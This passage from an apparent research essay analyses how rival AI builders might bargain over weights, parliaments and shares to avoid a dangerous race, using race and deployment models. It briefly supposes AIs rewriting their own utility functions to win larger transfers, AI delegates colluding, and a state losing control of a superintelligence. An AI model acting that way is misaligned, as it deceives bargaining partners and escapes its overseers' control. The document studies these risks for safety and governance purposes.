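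"In proportion to the odds" could refer to the utilities, the resources or the weights. Tomasik works out a case in which the deep ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the animal welfarists 20 percent. The ecologists can get at most 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' utility. The Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so the weaker side gains 14 over what it expects from the race and the stronger side gains only 8. The weights that produce this outcome are roughly 0.6 and 0.4. If the parties used the odds themselves as weights, 0.8 and 0.2, the AI would give the welfarists 12.5, which is less than the 20 they expect from the race, so they would refuse.

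Builders who want a deal in proportion to strength would therefore do better to apply the odds outside the weights, for example by raising A's gain in the Nash product to the power 0.6 and B's to the power 0.4. In the linear example, A then takes 60 percent of the surplus and the split is exactly 0.60 to 0.40. But this counts A's strength twice, once in the disagreement point and again in the exponents.

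An obvious objection is that a stronger builder doesn't necessarily have better values. It may be ahead because it stole a rival's code, skipped safety tests or happened to be based in a rich country. Tomasik accepts that bargains weighted by strength amount to "might makes right", which offends common intuitions about fairness and democracy, but sees "no way around it". A strong party that cares about everyone equally can still bring that concern into the deal as part of its own values.

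Tomasik's reply is right about the minimum that each side must receive. Nobody can make A accept less than 0.42 while A is free to race. But the parties do not have to divide the other 0.30 according to strength. In the linear example, an equal split gives A 0.50, which A would prefer to racing unless its chance of winning rose above about 71 percent. The more destructive the race, the more freedom the parties have to apply other principles. Alexander also suggests that powerful AIs might depart from pure power weighting to do better in cases where they turn out to be the weak ones.

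A democratic compromise might weight each side's values by the number of people who hold them. Tomasik credits a version of this to Adrian Hutter, who represents each value system as an arrow whose length is the number of its supporters and adds the arrows together. Tomasik would make the length each side's power instead. If a side that values paperclips is twice as powerful as one that values staples, the combined utility function gives paperclips twice the weight of staples.

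Tomasik then imagines that someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple side can now offer to include paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources, and both sides would gain. Neither side's population or chance of winning has changed, but the staple side has more to offer, which adding arrows doesn't reflect.

Weighting by population can also produce a deal that A would refuse. If B represents twice as many people as A, A's weight is one third and B's is two thirds. With B's square-root utility, those weights are just enough to make the AI give B everything, so A would rather race.

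### Finding a common scale

Giving each party equal weight sounds simpler. Harsanyi favoured this for social welfare because someone who did not yet know which person they would be would want everyone to count equally. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* also argues for impartial weights in a compromise between agents with different values, but for a more self-interested reason. Suppose two agents each sometimes have to choose between a benefit to themselves and a very slightly larger benefit to the other. If both favour their own values even a little, they will pass up exchanges that would leave both better off over time. Oesterheld had no general proof, but Treutlein later proved that parties who maximise different weighted sums always miss some gains when each party controls its own resources and the possible trade-offs are smooth.

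Impartiality requires a common scale. Multiplying every number in a utility function by 100 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but gives it 100 times the weight when it is added to other people's. In Oesterheld's example, a person who likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla would make the same choices whether the flavours are scored 4 and 1 or 400 and 100, but in a sum the second version would far outweigh everyone else's tastes. Normalisation picks one version of each party's function before adding them, so choosing a normalisation method amounts to choosing the weights.

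Range normalisation sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld gives two reasons why a party might reject it. A millionaire who makes such a deal with a beggar would have to spend half of her resources on the beggar's wishes and would get almost nothing in return. Even between equals, the method favours some kinds of preference over others. Suppose one agent cares mostly about something that is almost never achievable, and another sorts all outcomes into good and bad. The AI will spend most of its time serving the second agent, because it can often move that agent from 0 to 1, while most of its choices move the first by only a small fraction.

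Other methods use other features of the utility function, and the LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* lists the maximum, minimum, mean, variance and mean difference as candidates. Variance normalisation assumes a probability for each outcome, then rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have shown that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives every party equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option wins.

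Treutlein answers with a small counterexample. Two parties each get a utility of 0 if they don't cooperate. The first could make a concession that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the second's by 3. The second can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities have the same variance, so the normalised sum is higher with the concession, and the first party ends up worse off for taking part. The example is extreme, because no outcome would make the first party better off than it already is. Still, it shows that equal voting power does not guarantee that everyone benefits.

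For the race between A and B, with B's utility equal to the square root of its share, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A's weight | B's weight | B's share of resources | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning used as weights | 0.60 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.33 |
| Equal weights after range normalisation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Nash solution | 0.48 | 0.52 | 29% | 0.54 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.48 | 0.52 | 30% | 0.55 |
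| Variance normalisation, all splits equally likely | 0.45 | 0.55 | 37.5% | 0.61 |
| Population, if B's is twice A's | 0.33 | 0.67 | 100% | 1.00 |

Only the last of these would lead A to resume racing. Among the others, moving 0.15 of the weight from A to B more than triples B's resources, so negotiators would have good reason to argue over differences as small as 0.01.

Oesterheld prefers weights that let everyone gain equally from the compromise, or perhaps in proportion to the resources they bring. This still requires a common scale, but a mistake in the scale does less damage because it makes the gains unequal without turning any of them into losses. Sometimes no weights can achieve this. Oesterheld describes three people with different tastes who own strawberry and vanilla cakes and could all gain by swapping. If their utilities are linear, maximizing a weighted sum gives each flavour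 to the person with the highest weighted utility for it. Since there are two flavours and three people, somebody gets nothing unless two of them tie exactly.

Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, tried to make the utility scale reflect each party's power. Each party's utility is set to 0 at the default outcome and 1 if it could dictate all of the other's decisions. In the post's example, a galactic republic meets a slug that may own one leaf. This scaling magnifies the republic's utility enormously, because the republic could gain at most a leaf, and shrinks the slug's to almost nothing, because the slug could gain a galaxy. The AI then maximises the sum of the scaled utilities, so it mostly ignores the slug.

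This works for slugs but not for near equals. Dai pointed out in the comments that if two parties have linear utilities and one owns slightly more than the other, the richer party gets everything. The same would happen to B in the linear version of the race. Another commenter noticed that a party would then refuse a gift that benefited both sides if it benefited the other side slightly more, because the party would lose its lead and everything it owned. Armstrong replied that a party who knew nothing about its future partners could expect to win such deals as often as it lost them, but A and B already know who is ahead.

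### When sharing is cheap

Diminishing returns reduce the share of resources that B gets in the bargaining, but they also mean that B needs less to be satisfied. With square-root utility, B needs only about 8 percent of the resources to match the 0.28 that it expects from the race. B needs much less if each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, as in Forethought's example, where the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If defeat and disaster both left B with 1 unit, about 13 of the 10,000 units would make B indifferent between the deal and the race. If A's utility were linear, the Nash solution would give B about 11 percent of the resources, which B would value at 76 percent of total victory.

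Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" model assumes logarithmic returns of this kind. Treutlein compares it with a model based on square roots and finds that the logarithmic version yields larger gains from trade. When each side thinks it less likely that anyone with the other's values exists to return the favour, it concedes less and expects less back. The gains then fall roughly with the square of that probability under square-root returns, but more slowly under logarithmic returns. Builders who doubt that a rival will reciprocate face a similar calculation, so mistrust should do less damage to a deal between parties who are easy to satisfy.

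Tomasik, who credits Carl Shulman with the point about risk aversion, gives the example of an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. Her chance of winning the universe in a race is tiny, but almost any compromise could give her one copy, so nearly all of her expected utility depends on whether there is a compromise. Many ordinary human wishes may also need only a small share of the universe. The wishes of states and ambitious founders are harder to guess, and they might not see diminishing returns until they are well ahead of everyone else.

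### Values that the other side cannot see

Because the party that is easier to satisfy gets less, B has an incentive to pretend to be harder to satisfy. If B claims that its utility is linear and A believes it, the Nash split gives B 0.43 of the resources instead of 0.29. B's true utility rises from 0.54 to 0.66, while A's falls. B could also exaggerate its strength. If B persuaded A in the linear case that the race was even, the split would be 50-50 instead of 57-43 in A's favor.

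Each method of normalisation gives parties a reason to lie in a different way. Under range normalisation, an agent that strongly wants something almost unachievable would gain by hiding that desire, because its everyday preferences would then fill the scale from 0 to 1. One of Armstrong's commenters went further and argued that parties under Armstrong's rule would do best to change their actual utility functions to attract transfers. People can do this only to a limited extent, but an AI that can rewrite itself could do it thoroughly, and an inspector who read its code would find that it really had the preferences it reported.

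Payments between the parties can reveal how much each one values what they are dividing. In the LessWrong post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, each of which Alice can exchange for a cent and Bob for $10 million. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, because neither solution depends on the size of the stakes. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her half of the $1 billion he gets for them, and her willingness to sell shows that he values them more.

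One suggested way to learn such private valuations is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. But this assumes that everyone has enough money to express what they want, and money may mean little to parties who are dividing the whole future. Tomasik also cites research on sacred values, such as those in disputes over holy lands, which found that offers of cash made people less willing to compromise. They were more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another.

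The post suggests trading the weights themselves, as Critch's machine in effect does when it settles bets between its owners. If B cares a lot about one clause of a treaty, it could give up two points of weight to get that clause. Because B would lose something real, the offer is more believable than a speech. But if both parties value resources linearly, a point of weight may be worth nothing or everything.

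Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, measure how much a party likes a policy without asking for utilities. A policy's score is the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better. Both parties' scores are comparable because they refer to the same set of policies. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. If A and B are choosing how to divide resources and every split counts equally, the result is 50-50, however fast B's returns diminish.

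Their procedure leads the parties to this outcome even if the person running it knows nothing about what they want. A proposes a set of policies. B either picks one or replies with another set at least as large, from which A must choose.

Suppose A offers only the splits that give it at least 70 percent. These are 30 percent of the possible splits, so B can reply with all the splits that give A between 0 and 30 percent, and A can then get at most 30. A does best by offering every split that gives it at least 50 percent. If B rejected that offer, its harshest reply would be every split that gives A between 0 and 50 percent, and A would choose 50, so B gains nothing by rejecting the offer instead of accepting 50 at once. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the procedure always ends at their compromise if both parties reason correctly about each other's moves.

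B gains nothing here by claiming to be greedy, because the procedure doesn't use that information. The parties would argue instead about how to measure the size of a set. The proof allows almost any measure, and one that gave more weight to splits favouring A would shift the result towards A. To reach the Nash split of 57-43, for example, the parties would have to count the splits that give A more than 57 percent as half of all the possibilities.

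The model also has no disagreement point. Neither party can walk away once the procedure starts, so if A expected more than 0.50 from the race, it would refuse to begin. Someone also has to enforce the rule about size. In the paper's example, the quarrel between Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus in 59 BC, the Roman senate could have acted as arbitrator, but two superpowers racing to build AI have no such arbitrator.

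## Parliament models that use delegates instead of a formula

Rivals who can't agree on a formula for the weights could agree on a procedure instead. In a moral parliament, each value system gets delegates in proportion to its weight. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person or machine they serve does what they decide.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed an imaginary parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. An action might raise total happiness by 5 units and lower average happiness by 2, and someone unsure which of the two matters has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss. In the parliament, each theory gets seats in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is.

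Someone who gave 90 percent credence to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, which aims at the most happiness overall, would live mostly for themselves. But the utilitarian delegates could give up influence on most issues in return for more influence on the one they care about most, so this person might still donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left many details unspecified.

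### When the seats belong to rivals

A person who is 60 percent sure of a theory can give it 60 of 100 seats without anyone else's approval, but rival builders must agree on how many seats each of them gets. They therefore face the same dispute over seats that they had over weights.

Unlike moral theories, builders can also leave the parliament. Suppose the parliament drew one of its 100 seats at random and gave total victory to whichever builder, A or B, held that seat. With the race payoffs used earlier, both builders would stay only if A held between 42 and 72 seats.

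The one-person version also has somebody in charge, who decides which questions to put to the parliament and can ignore an absurd answer. Rival builders have no shared judgement to rely on, so they would also have to bargain over rules for these decisions and write them down in advance.

### Voting by lottery

Newberry and Ord (2021) give the most detailed version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, and tentatively favour proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

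When an option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, every vote changes the odds, so even a small party has something to offer, whereas under majority rule a party with 51 of 100 seats can ignore the rest. A party also cannot gain seats by claiming that every issue is vital to it, but under some of the normalisation methods such exaggeration can increase its influence.

Suppose builder A has 60 delegates and builder B has 40. Each builder values its own plan at 1, the other's at 0, and a third, compromise plan at 0.7. Under majority rule, A passes its own plan and B gets nothing. If each plan's chance of winning instead equals its share of the vote, and both sides vote for their own plans, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. If all 100 delegates vote for the compromise, it is certain to win and both builders get 0.7.

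Both sides therefore have a reason to agree on the third plan, but each also has a reason to break the agreement when it votes. The table gives A's expected utility first, then B's:

| | B votes for the third plan | B votes for its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| A votes for the third plan | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.42, 0.82 |
| A votes for its own plan | 0.88, 0.28 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Each side does better by voting for its own plan, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Newberry and Ord let the delegates make deals, but the compromise plan wins only if the deals are binding. One remedy is a conditional ballot, which counts A's votes for the compromise plan only if B's delegates vote for it too.

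The procedure doesn't determine how the parties share the gains from a deal. A could insist on casting 20 of its votes for its own plan. A would then expect 0.76 and B 0.56, which is still better for B than the 0.40 it would expect without a deal. The negotiators would face the same bargaining problems as in the previous section, with 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B as the starting point.

The parliament can still give a weaker party something when a blend would give it nothing. Suppose the third plan were worth only 0.55 to each side. An AI using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would choose A's plan, which scores 0.6, over the third plan, which scores 0.55, and B would get nothing. In the parliament, 20 of A's delegates could vote for A's plan while the other 80 delegates voted for the third. A would expect 0.64 and B 0.44, so both would do better than without a deal.

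Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage of the parliament that some versions could choose compromises that no set of weights would select. That seems wrong for a case like this one if the delegates use proportional chances voting. If the seats were split 50-50 and the third plan were worth 0.45 to each side, no weights would select it, but the delegates wouldn't either, because each side expects 0.5 from the lottery.

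### Believing in the lottery

A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposes. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this rule. The imaginary delegates have the same reason to compromise as under a real lottery, and the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

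Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would see through this, at least over time. They can stipulate that imaginary delegates remain ignorant, but nobody can do that for a rival company or government. If A knew that the most votes would win, its 60 seats would give it everything, so it would have no reason to compromise.

Rivals therefore need a real lottery, to be held unless they all vote for one plan. If talks fail, A has to accept a 40 percent chance that the smaller party gets its way entirely. A real lottery could also settle Dai's dispute between the paperclip and staple AIs.

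### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and treat the theories as bargainers. They use the Nash solution with exponents, but each exponent is the credence in a theory instead of a builder's strength. Their example has the same payoffs as the first vote above and sets the disagreement point at zero for both sides. The solution selects the third plan whenever the credence in A is between 0.3 and 0.7.

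Their first difficulty is that moral theories have no obvious disagreement point, since nothing happens when theories fail to agree. The disagreement point could be the worst available outcome for each theory, or the result of picking one theory at random to decide, with each theory's chance equal to its credence. The choice affects the answer. With 0.6 and 0.4 as the disagreement point, the solution gives A's plan about a 12 percent chance and the third plan the rest. Builders largely avoid this difficulty because they can use the outcome they expect from the race as their disagreement point.

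A second difficulty concerns splitting resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a charity budget and is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. If each theory values money linearly, their solution can split the budget according to his credences, as many people feel drawn to do. But under that solution, it is equally good to toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to one cause. They doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin toss. Government leaders who wanted a guaranteed share of the future would presumably object too, which would suggest that their utility isn't linear in resources.

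In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. That method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results, much as a blend does. In the published version, they leave open which is better. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant have since developed another bargaining method in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), based on the intuition that credence in a theory should determine that theory's share. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

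### Trading votes across issues

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found another problem, which matters more for rivals. The result can depend on whether the parties settle issues together or separately. In their example, Jenny splits her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction work. Common-sense morality is strongly against the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

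If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. On a scale from −10 to 10, the two tosses score an average of 0 under each theory. If she treats them as one decision, she can fund the extinction work and kill nobody, which scores 9 under both theories.

Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma over how much to include in each motion. A parliament that votes on one issue at a time can make a series of decisions that every party likes less than some other series. A single motion covering every future decision would avoid this, but nobody could work out the answer. They recommend using common sense to decide how much to include, but two rivals may not agree on what is sensible.

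A builder could instead concede one issue now in return for support on another later. That would work only if the other side kept its promise once it had what it wanted.

### Who writes the ballot

Control over the list of options can be worth more than extra seats. Suppose only A may propose compromises, and some plan is worth 0.9 to A and 0.41 to B. A can offer that plan and leave out the one worth 0.7 to each side. B should accept, because it would expect only 0.40 from the lottery.

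Letting everyone propose options creates a different danger. Suppose a group with 5 seats out of 100 proposes something that would kill everybody. A majority vote would easily reject it, but a real lottery would give it a 5 percent chance. The others would concede a lot to have it withdrawn, so the group could gain from the threat even if it didn't want to carry it out. Builders using a lottery would need to agree beforehand which options nobody may propose.

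With three builders, majority voting can also produce a cycle. Suppose each holds a third of the seats. The first ranks three plans X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. If the parliament votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining plan, the remaining plan always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. Newberry and Ord call such intransitivity a major theoretical defect.

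Dividing up the parties is less of a problem. Under a rule that follows the theory with the highest credence, someone with 9 percent credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism would have to follow egoism. In a parliament of 100 delegates who vote individually, the ten utilitarian groups still cast 90 votes when they want the same thing. Likewise, a builder gains nothing by dividing its 60 seats between two subsidiaries.

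Splitting an option into several versions can still change the result if the delegates believe a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes actually wins. Suppose A's 60 delegates like three versions of their plan almost equally and cast 20 votes for each, while B's 40 delegates all vote for one plan. A real lottery would give A a 60 percent chance of getting one of its versions. Under the pretended lottery, B's plan wins with 40 votes. A's delegates had no reason to unite behind one version, because they thought only their total mattered.

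### Changing the seats later

Newberry and Ord mostly set aside the question of when to reassign seats, imagining a parliament already in session with its seats filled. One person can reassign seats whenever their beliefs change, but among rivals any reassignment transfers power from one to another.

The parties couldn't safely let delegates vote on seat allocation as they would on an ordinary motion. Under majority rule, A could use its 60 seats to take the other 40. Under proportional chances, if each side proposed to take every seat, a single draw would give one of them permanent control. Minorities are protected only if these votes can't change the rule for assigning seats.

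Fixed seats would be simple, but a builder that later grew much stronger might prefer to leave. The builders could instead agree on a formula for changing the seats later, such as Critch's rule, which moves weight towards whoever predicted events better. A formula based on strength would give each builder a reason to keep gaining power after signing.

Repeated votes also make a lottery riskier. If an irreversible plan gets 5 percent of the votes each year for 20 years, it has about a 64 percent chance of winning at least once. Builders would need a stricter rule for irreversible decisions.

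### A parliament of AIs

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose such a rule for a different purpose. They worry about arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, so people have no good reason to trust those values. A capable AI might find such an argument convincing and abandon the values its builders gave it.

One proposal gives power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, but none to any member alone. The parliament acts only if a high proportion of its members vote in favor. An argument that misled one member would be less likely to mislead them all, and most of the parliament's mistakes would be failures to act, which people could correct by updating the members.

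Dale and Saad describe a possible test with three copies of GPT-4, one fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes in moral duties and prohibitions) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad. They would then have the copies vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person was hypothetical. A single vote against would block the killing.

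They do not report running this test, so their case rests mainly on an analogy with human parliaments, which tend to be slow and can reverse their decisions. Much depends on how different the members are. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an action, and their errors were independent, all three would approve it only one time in a thousand. If they always made the same errors, the chance would still be 10 percent. Three copies of one model might well share many errors, even after fine-tuning.

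Dale and Saad accept that the approach suits only situations in which waiting is safer than acting, which rules out combat and motorway driving. It could also fail for two builders with a third competitor close behind them. A large parliament that required consensus might never act.

Rival builders who wanted to share power through this design would have to decide whether to let delegates make deals. Bostrom's delegates reach compromises by bargaining, but Dale and Saad warn that letting AI members debate and make deals could lead to collusion or groupthink. They suggest that members might have to reason and vote independently, and also mention dividing the parliament into two bodies, one that debates and one whose members decide separately. Builders could use the first to negotiate and the second to check the result.

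A rule that required both builders' consent would also make the seat numbers irrelevant, because B, with 40 seats, could block a plan as easily as A, with 60. Their bargaining power would then depend on what happened while no plan passed. If A's existing AI systems kept running during that time, A could wait without losing much.

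## Whether a deal lowers the payoff from racing

The bargaining examples so far have treated the race as a fixed threat, with a 30 percent risk of disaster. In practice the builders would determine that risk, because each chooses how much care to take. A builder that would lose everything by coming second has a strong reason to skip safety work. A deal that guaranteed it part of the prize would weaken that reason, and race models give some idea of how much.

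### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

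A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important number, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little safety.

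In the simplest version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues consider this close to the real state of AI research, since organisations know their own resources but not how hard the problem is. In this version, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and a rival's success is worth e less to the team than its own, so beating a rival is worth se. The team therefore gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the teams settle on that safety level. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise.

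With two teams, µ = 0.5 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. Each team's expected payoff is only 0.125. If both were completely safe, each would expect 0.5, but either could then do better by lowering its safety level. Adding a third team raises the risk to 83 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, by sharing discoveries, or by "merging into joint projects or agreeing to common aims". A merger would also reduce the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues don't model an agreement on common aims or calculate how similar the aims would have to be.

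### From shares to enmity

Their formula can be applied to a simple deal, though this example is not from their paper. Two builders agree that whoever finishes first will use a share W of all resources for its own values and a share L for the other's. Both value resources linearly. A builder's own victory is then worth W to it, the rival's victory is worth L, and a disaster is still worth 0. Dividing these values by W sets the builder's own victory to 1, as the model requires, and the rival's to L/W. The effective enmity is therefore (W − L)/W.

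For two teams and µ = 0.5, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| Winner's and loser's shares | Effective enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-0 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 75-25 | 0.67 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 60-40 | 0.33 | 25% | 52% |
| 57-43 | 0.25 | 0% | 42% |
| 51-49 | 0.04 | 0% | 8% |

When no builder knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, giving the loser the first quarter of the prize reduces the risk by only 12.5 percentage points. Giving it another 15 percent of the prize reduces the risk by a further 37.5 points. The risk disappears once the winner keeps 57 percent or less. If builders had diminishing returns to resources, the same concessions would reduce the risk more. For example, if each builder's utility were the square root of its resources, a 75-25 deal would leave a risk of 41 percent, and the risk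 would disappear once the winner kept 64 percent or less.

These shares go to the winner and the loser, whichever builder each turns out to be. A blend could instead fix the shares for A and B in advance. If both builders promised to load a goal that gave A 60 percent and B 40 percent, A would get 60 percent no matter who finished first. Neither would have any reason to hurry, and enmity would be zero even though the shares were unequal.

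Enmity would return if the builders doubted the promise. Suppose both agree to an equal blend but think the winner is only 80 percent likely to honour it. If the winner would otherwise take everything, each builder expects 0.6 from winning and 0.4 from losing, just as in a 60-40 deal. In this example, the risk would fall to zero only if both thought the promise at least 86 percent likely to hold.

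A deal achieves less when everybody knows each other's capabilities. A laggard whose capability is Δ below the leader's can win only by setting its safety slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e to make overtaking unattractive. If the capability gap is 0.1 and the winner takes all, the leader's safety is only 0.1. A 60-40 deal raises it to 0.3, which is still very dangerous.

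Close races therefore remain risky unless the shares are nearly equal. This could complicate enforcement, because builders who inspect each other for compliance might also learn how close the race is. In the table, a 60-40 deal between builders who know everything carries a 52 percent risk, not much lower than the risk of a 75-25 deal between builders who know nothing.

### When a small lead decides the race

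The highest score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 88 percent at a decisiveness of 20.

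They find that greater enmity never makes the states more careful and usually makes them less careful, whether the states know both states' capabilities, only their own, or neither. When each state knows only its own capability, safety becomes complete as enmity approaches zero. This supports the basic case for a deal, but how much sharing is needed depends on how decisive the race is.

If neither state knows its capability, luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile. For the earlier example, with µ = 0.5 and a decisiveness of 5, their formula gives a risk of 51 percent instead of 75 in a winner-takes-all race, and 26 percent instead of 62.5 under a 75-25 deal. A 60-40 deal eliminates the risk. But their simulations with publicly known capabilities show that a highly decisive race can become as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. In such a race, a deal that left the winner moderately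 better off than the loser might barely reduce the danger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a field matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. If AI develops in the same way, shares that are equal enough to keep the builders careful early in the race might not be equal enough near the end.

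The loser can also cause a disaster while testing its own systems. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, the risk under a 60-40 deal rises from 25 to 37.5 percent by Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula in the original example without luck. Each builder now bears the full disadvantage of slowing down, but its caution reduces the overall risk by only half as much. This assumption seems closer to real AI development, in which companies run powerful systems long before anyone could be said to have won.

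They find that when a race is very decisive, it is more dangerous if rivals know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When the race is less decisive, knowing each other's capabilities makes it safer. A state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up, while one that only suspects it is behind may take more risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Inspections could therefore help or hurt, depending on how close the builders are in capability and how much luck affects who wins.

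Experiments offer some evidence that people respond to these incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made unsafe development more likely. It also cites earlier experiments in which people took more risks when a contest was closer to winner-takes-all, or when they were unlikely to win. Those contests had much smaller stakes than a race to build AI, so they support the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size.

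### Deploying too early

A builder also has to decide when to deploy its AI. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states that could each deploy first. Waiting allows more safety research, but the rival might deploy in the meantime. If the AI works, the first to deploy gets most of its value and the follower gets a share S. If it fails, both suffer the same loss, D.

Because D is the same for the leader and the follower, it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. The state prefers to lead if the AI's total value is above

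I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the AI works. A larger D doesn't change this threshold, so even a state that expects a terrible disaster may rush to deploy.

With a cost of 10 and a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold is 20 if the follower gets nothing. It rises to 40 if the follower gets a quarter and to 100 if the follower gets 40 percent. With equal shares, the threshold is infinite because the leader gets no more than the follower and also bears the cost of deployment.

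Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values at which a state would rather lead than follow, even though deploying makes it worse off on average. If D is 100 in this example, the range runs from 20 to 120 when the winner takes all. Giving the follower a 40 percent share shifts the range to between 100 and 200, so that share prevents reckless deployment of a less valuable AI but not of a more valuable one. The range disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 45 percent.

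The model probably overstates the pressure to deploy. The disaster cancels out only because Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys at the same moment and runs the same risk. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the disaster would count fully against deploying.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China should each prefer restraint as long as the other is also restrained. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack before the project was finished, the state building it might lose control of an AI stronger than any army, and whoever did control the AI could overthrow the government at home.

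In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, because each state does best to hold back if its rival does too. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, but they chose the numbers only to illustrate the argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice even against a rival who holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the belief that states should race even if their rivals hold back as central to the case for racing. It disputes that belief, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

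Sharing the prize can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Take two equally strong builders. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time but creates a 30 percent risk of disaster. If both race, the odds are even and the risk is 50 percent. The table gives one builder's expected payoff in each case:

| Winner's and loser's shares | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
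|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 75-25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 60-40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

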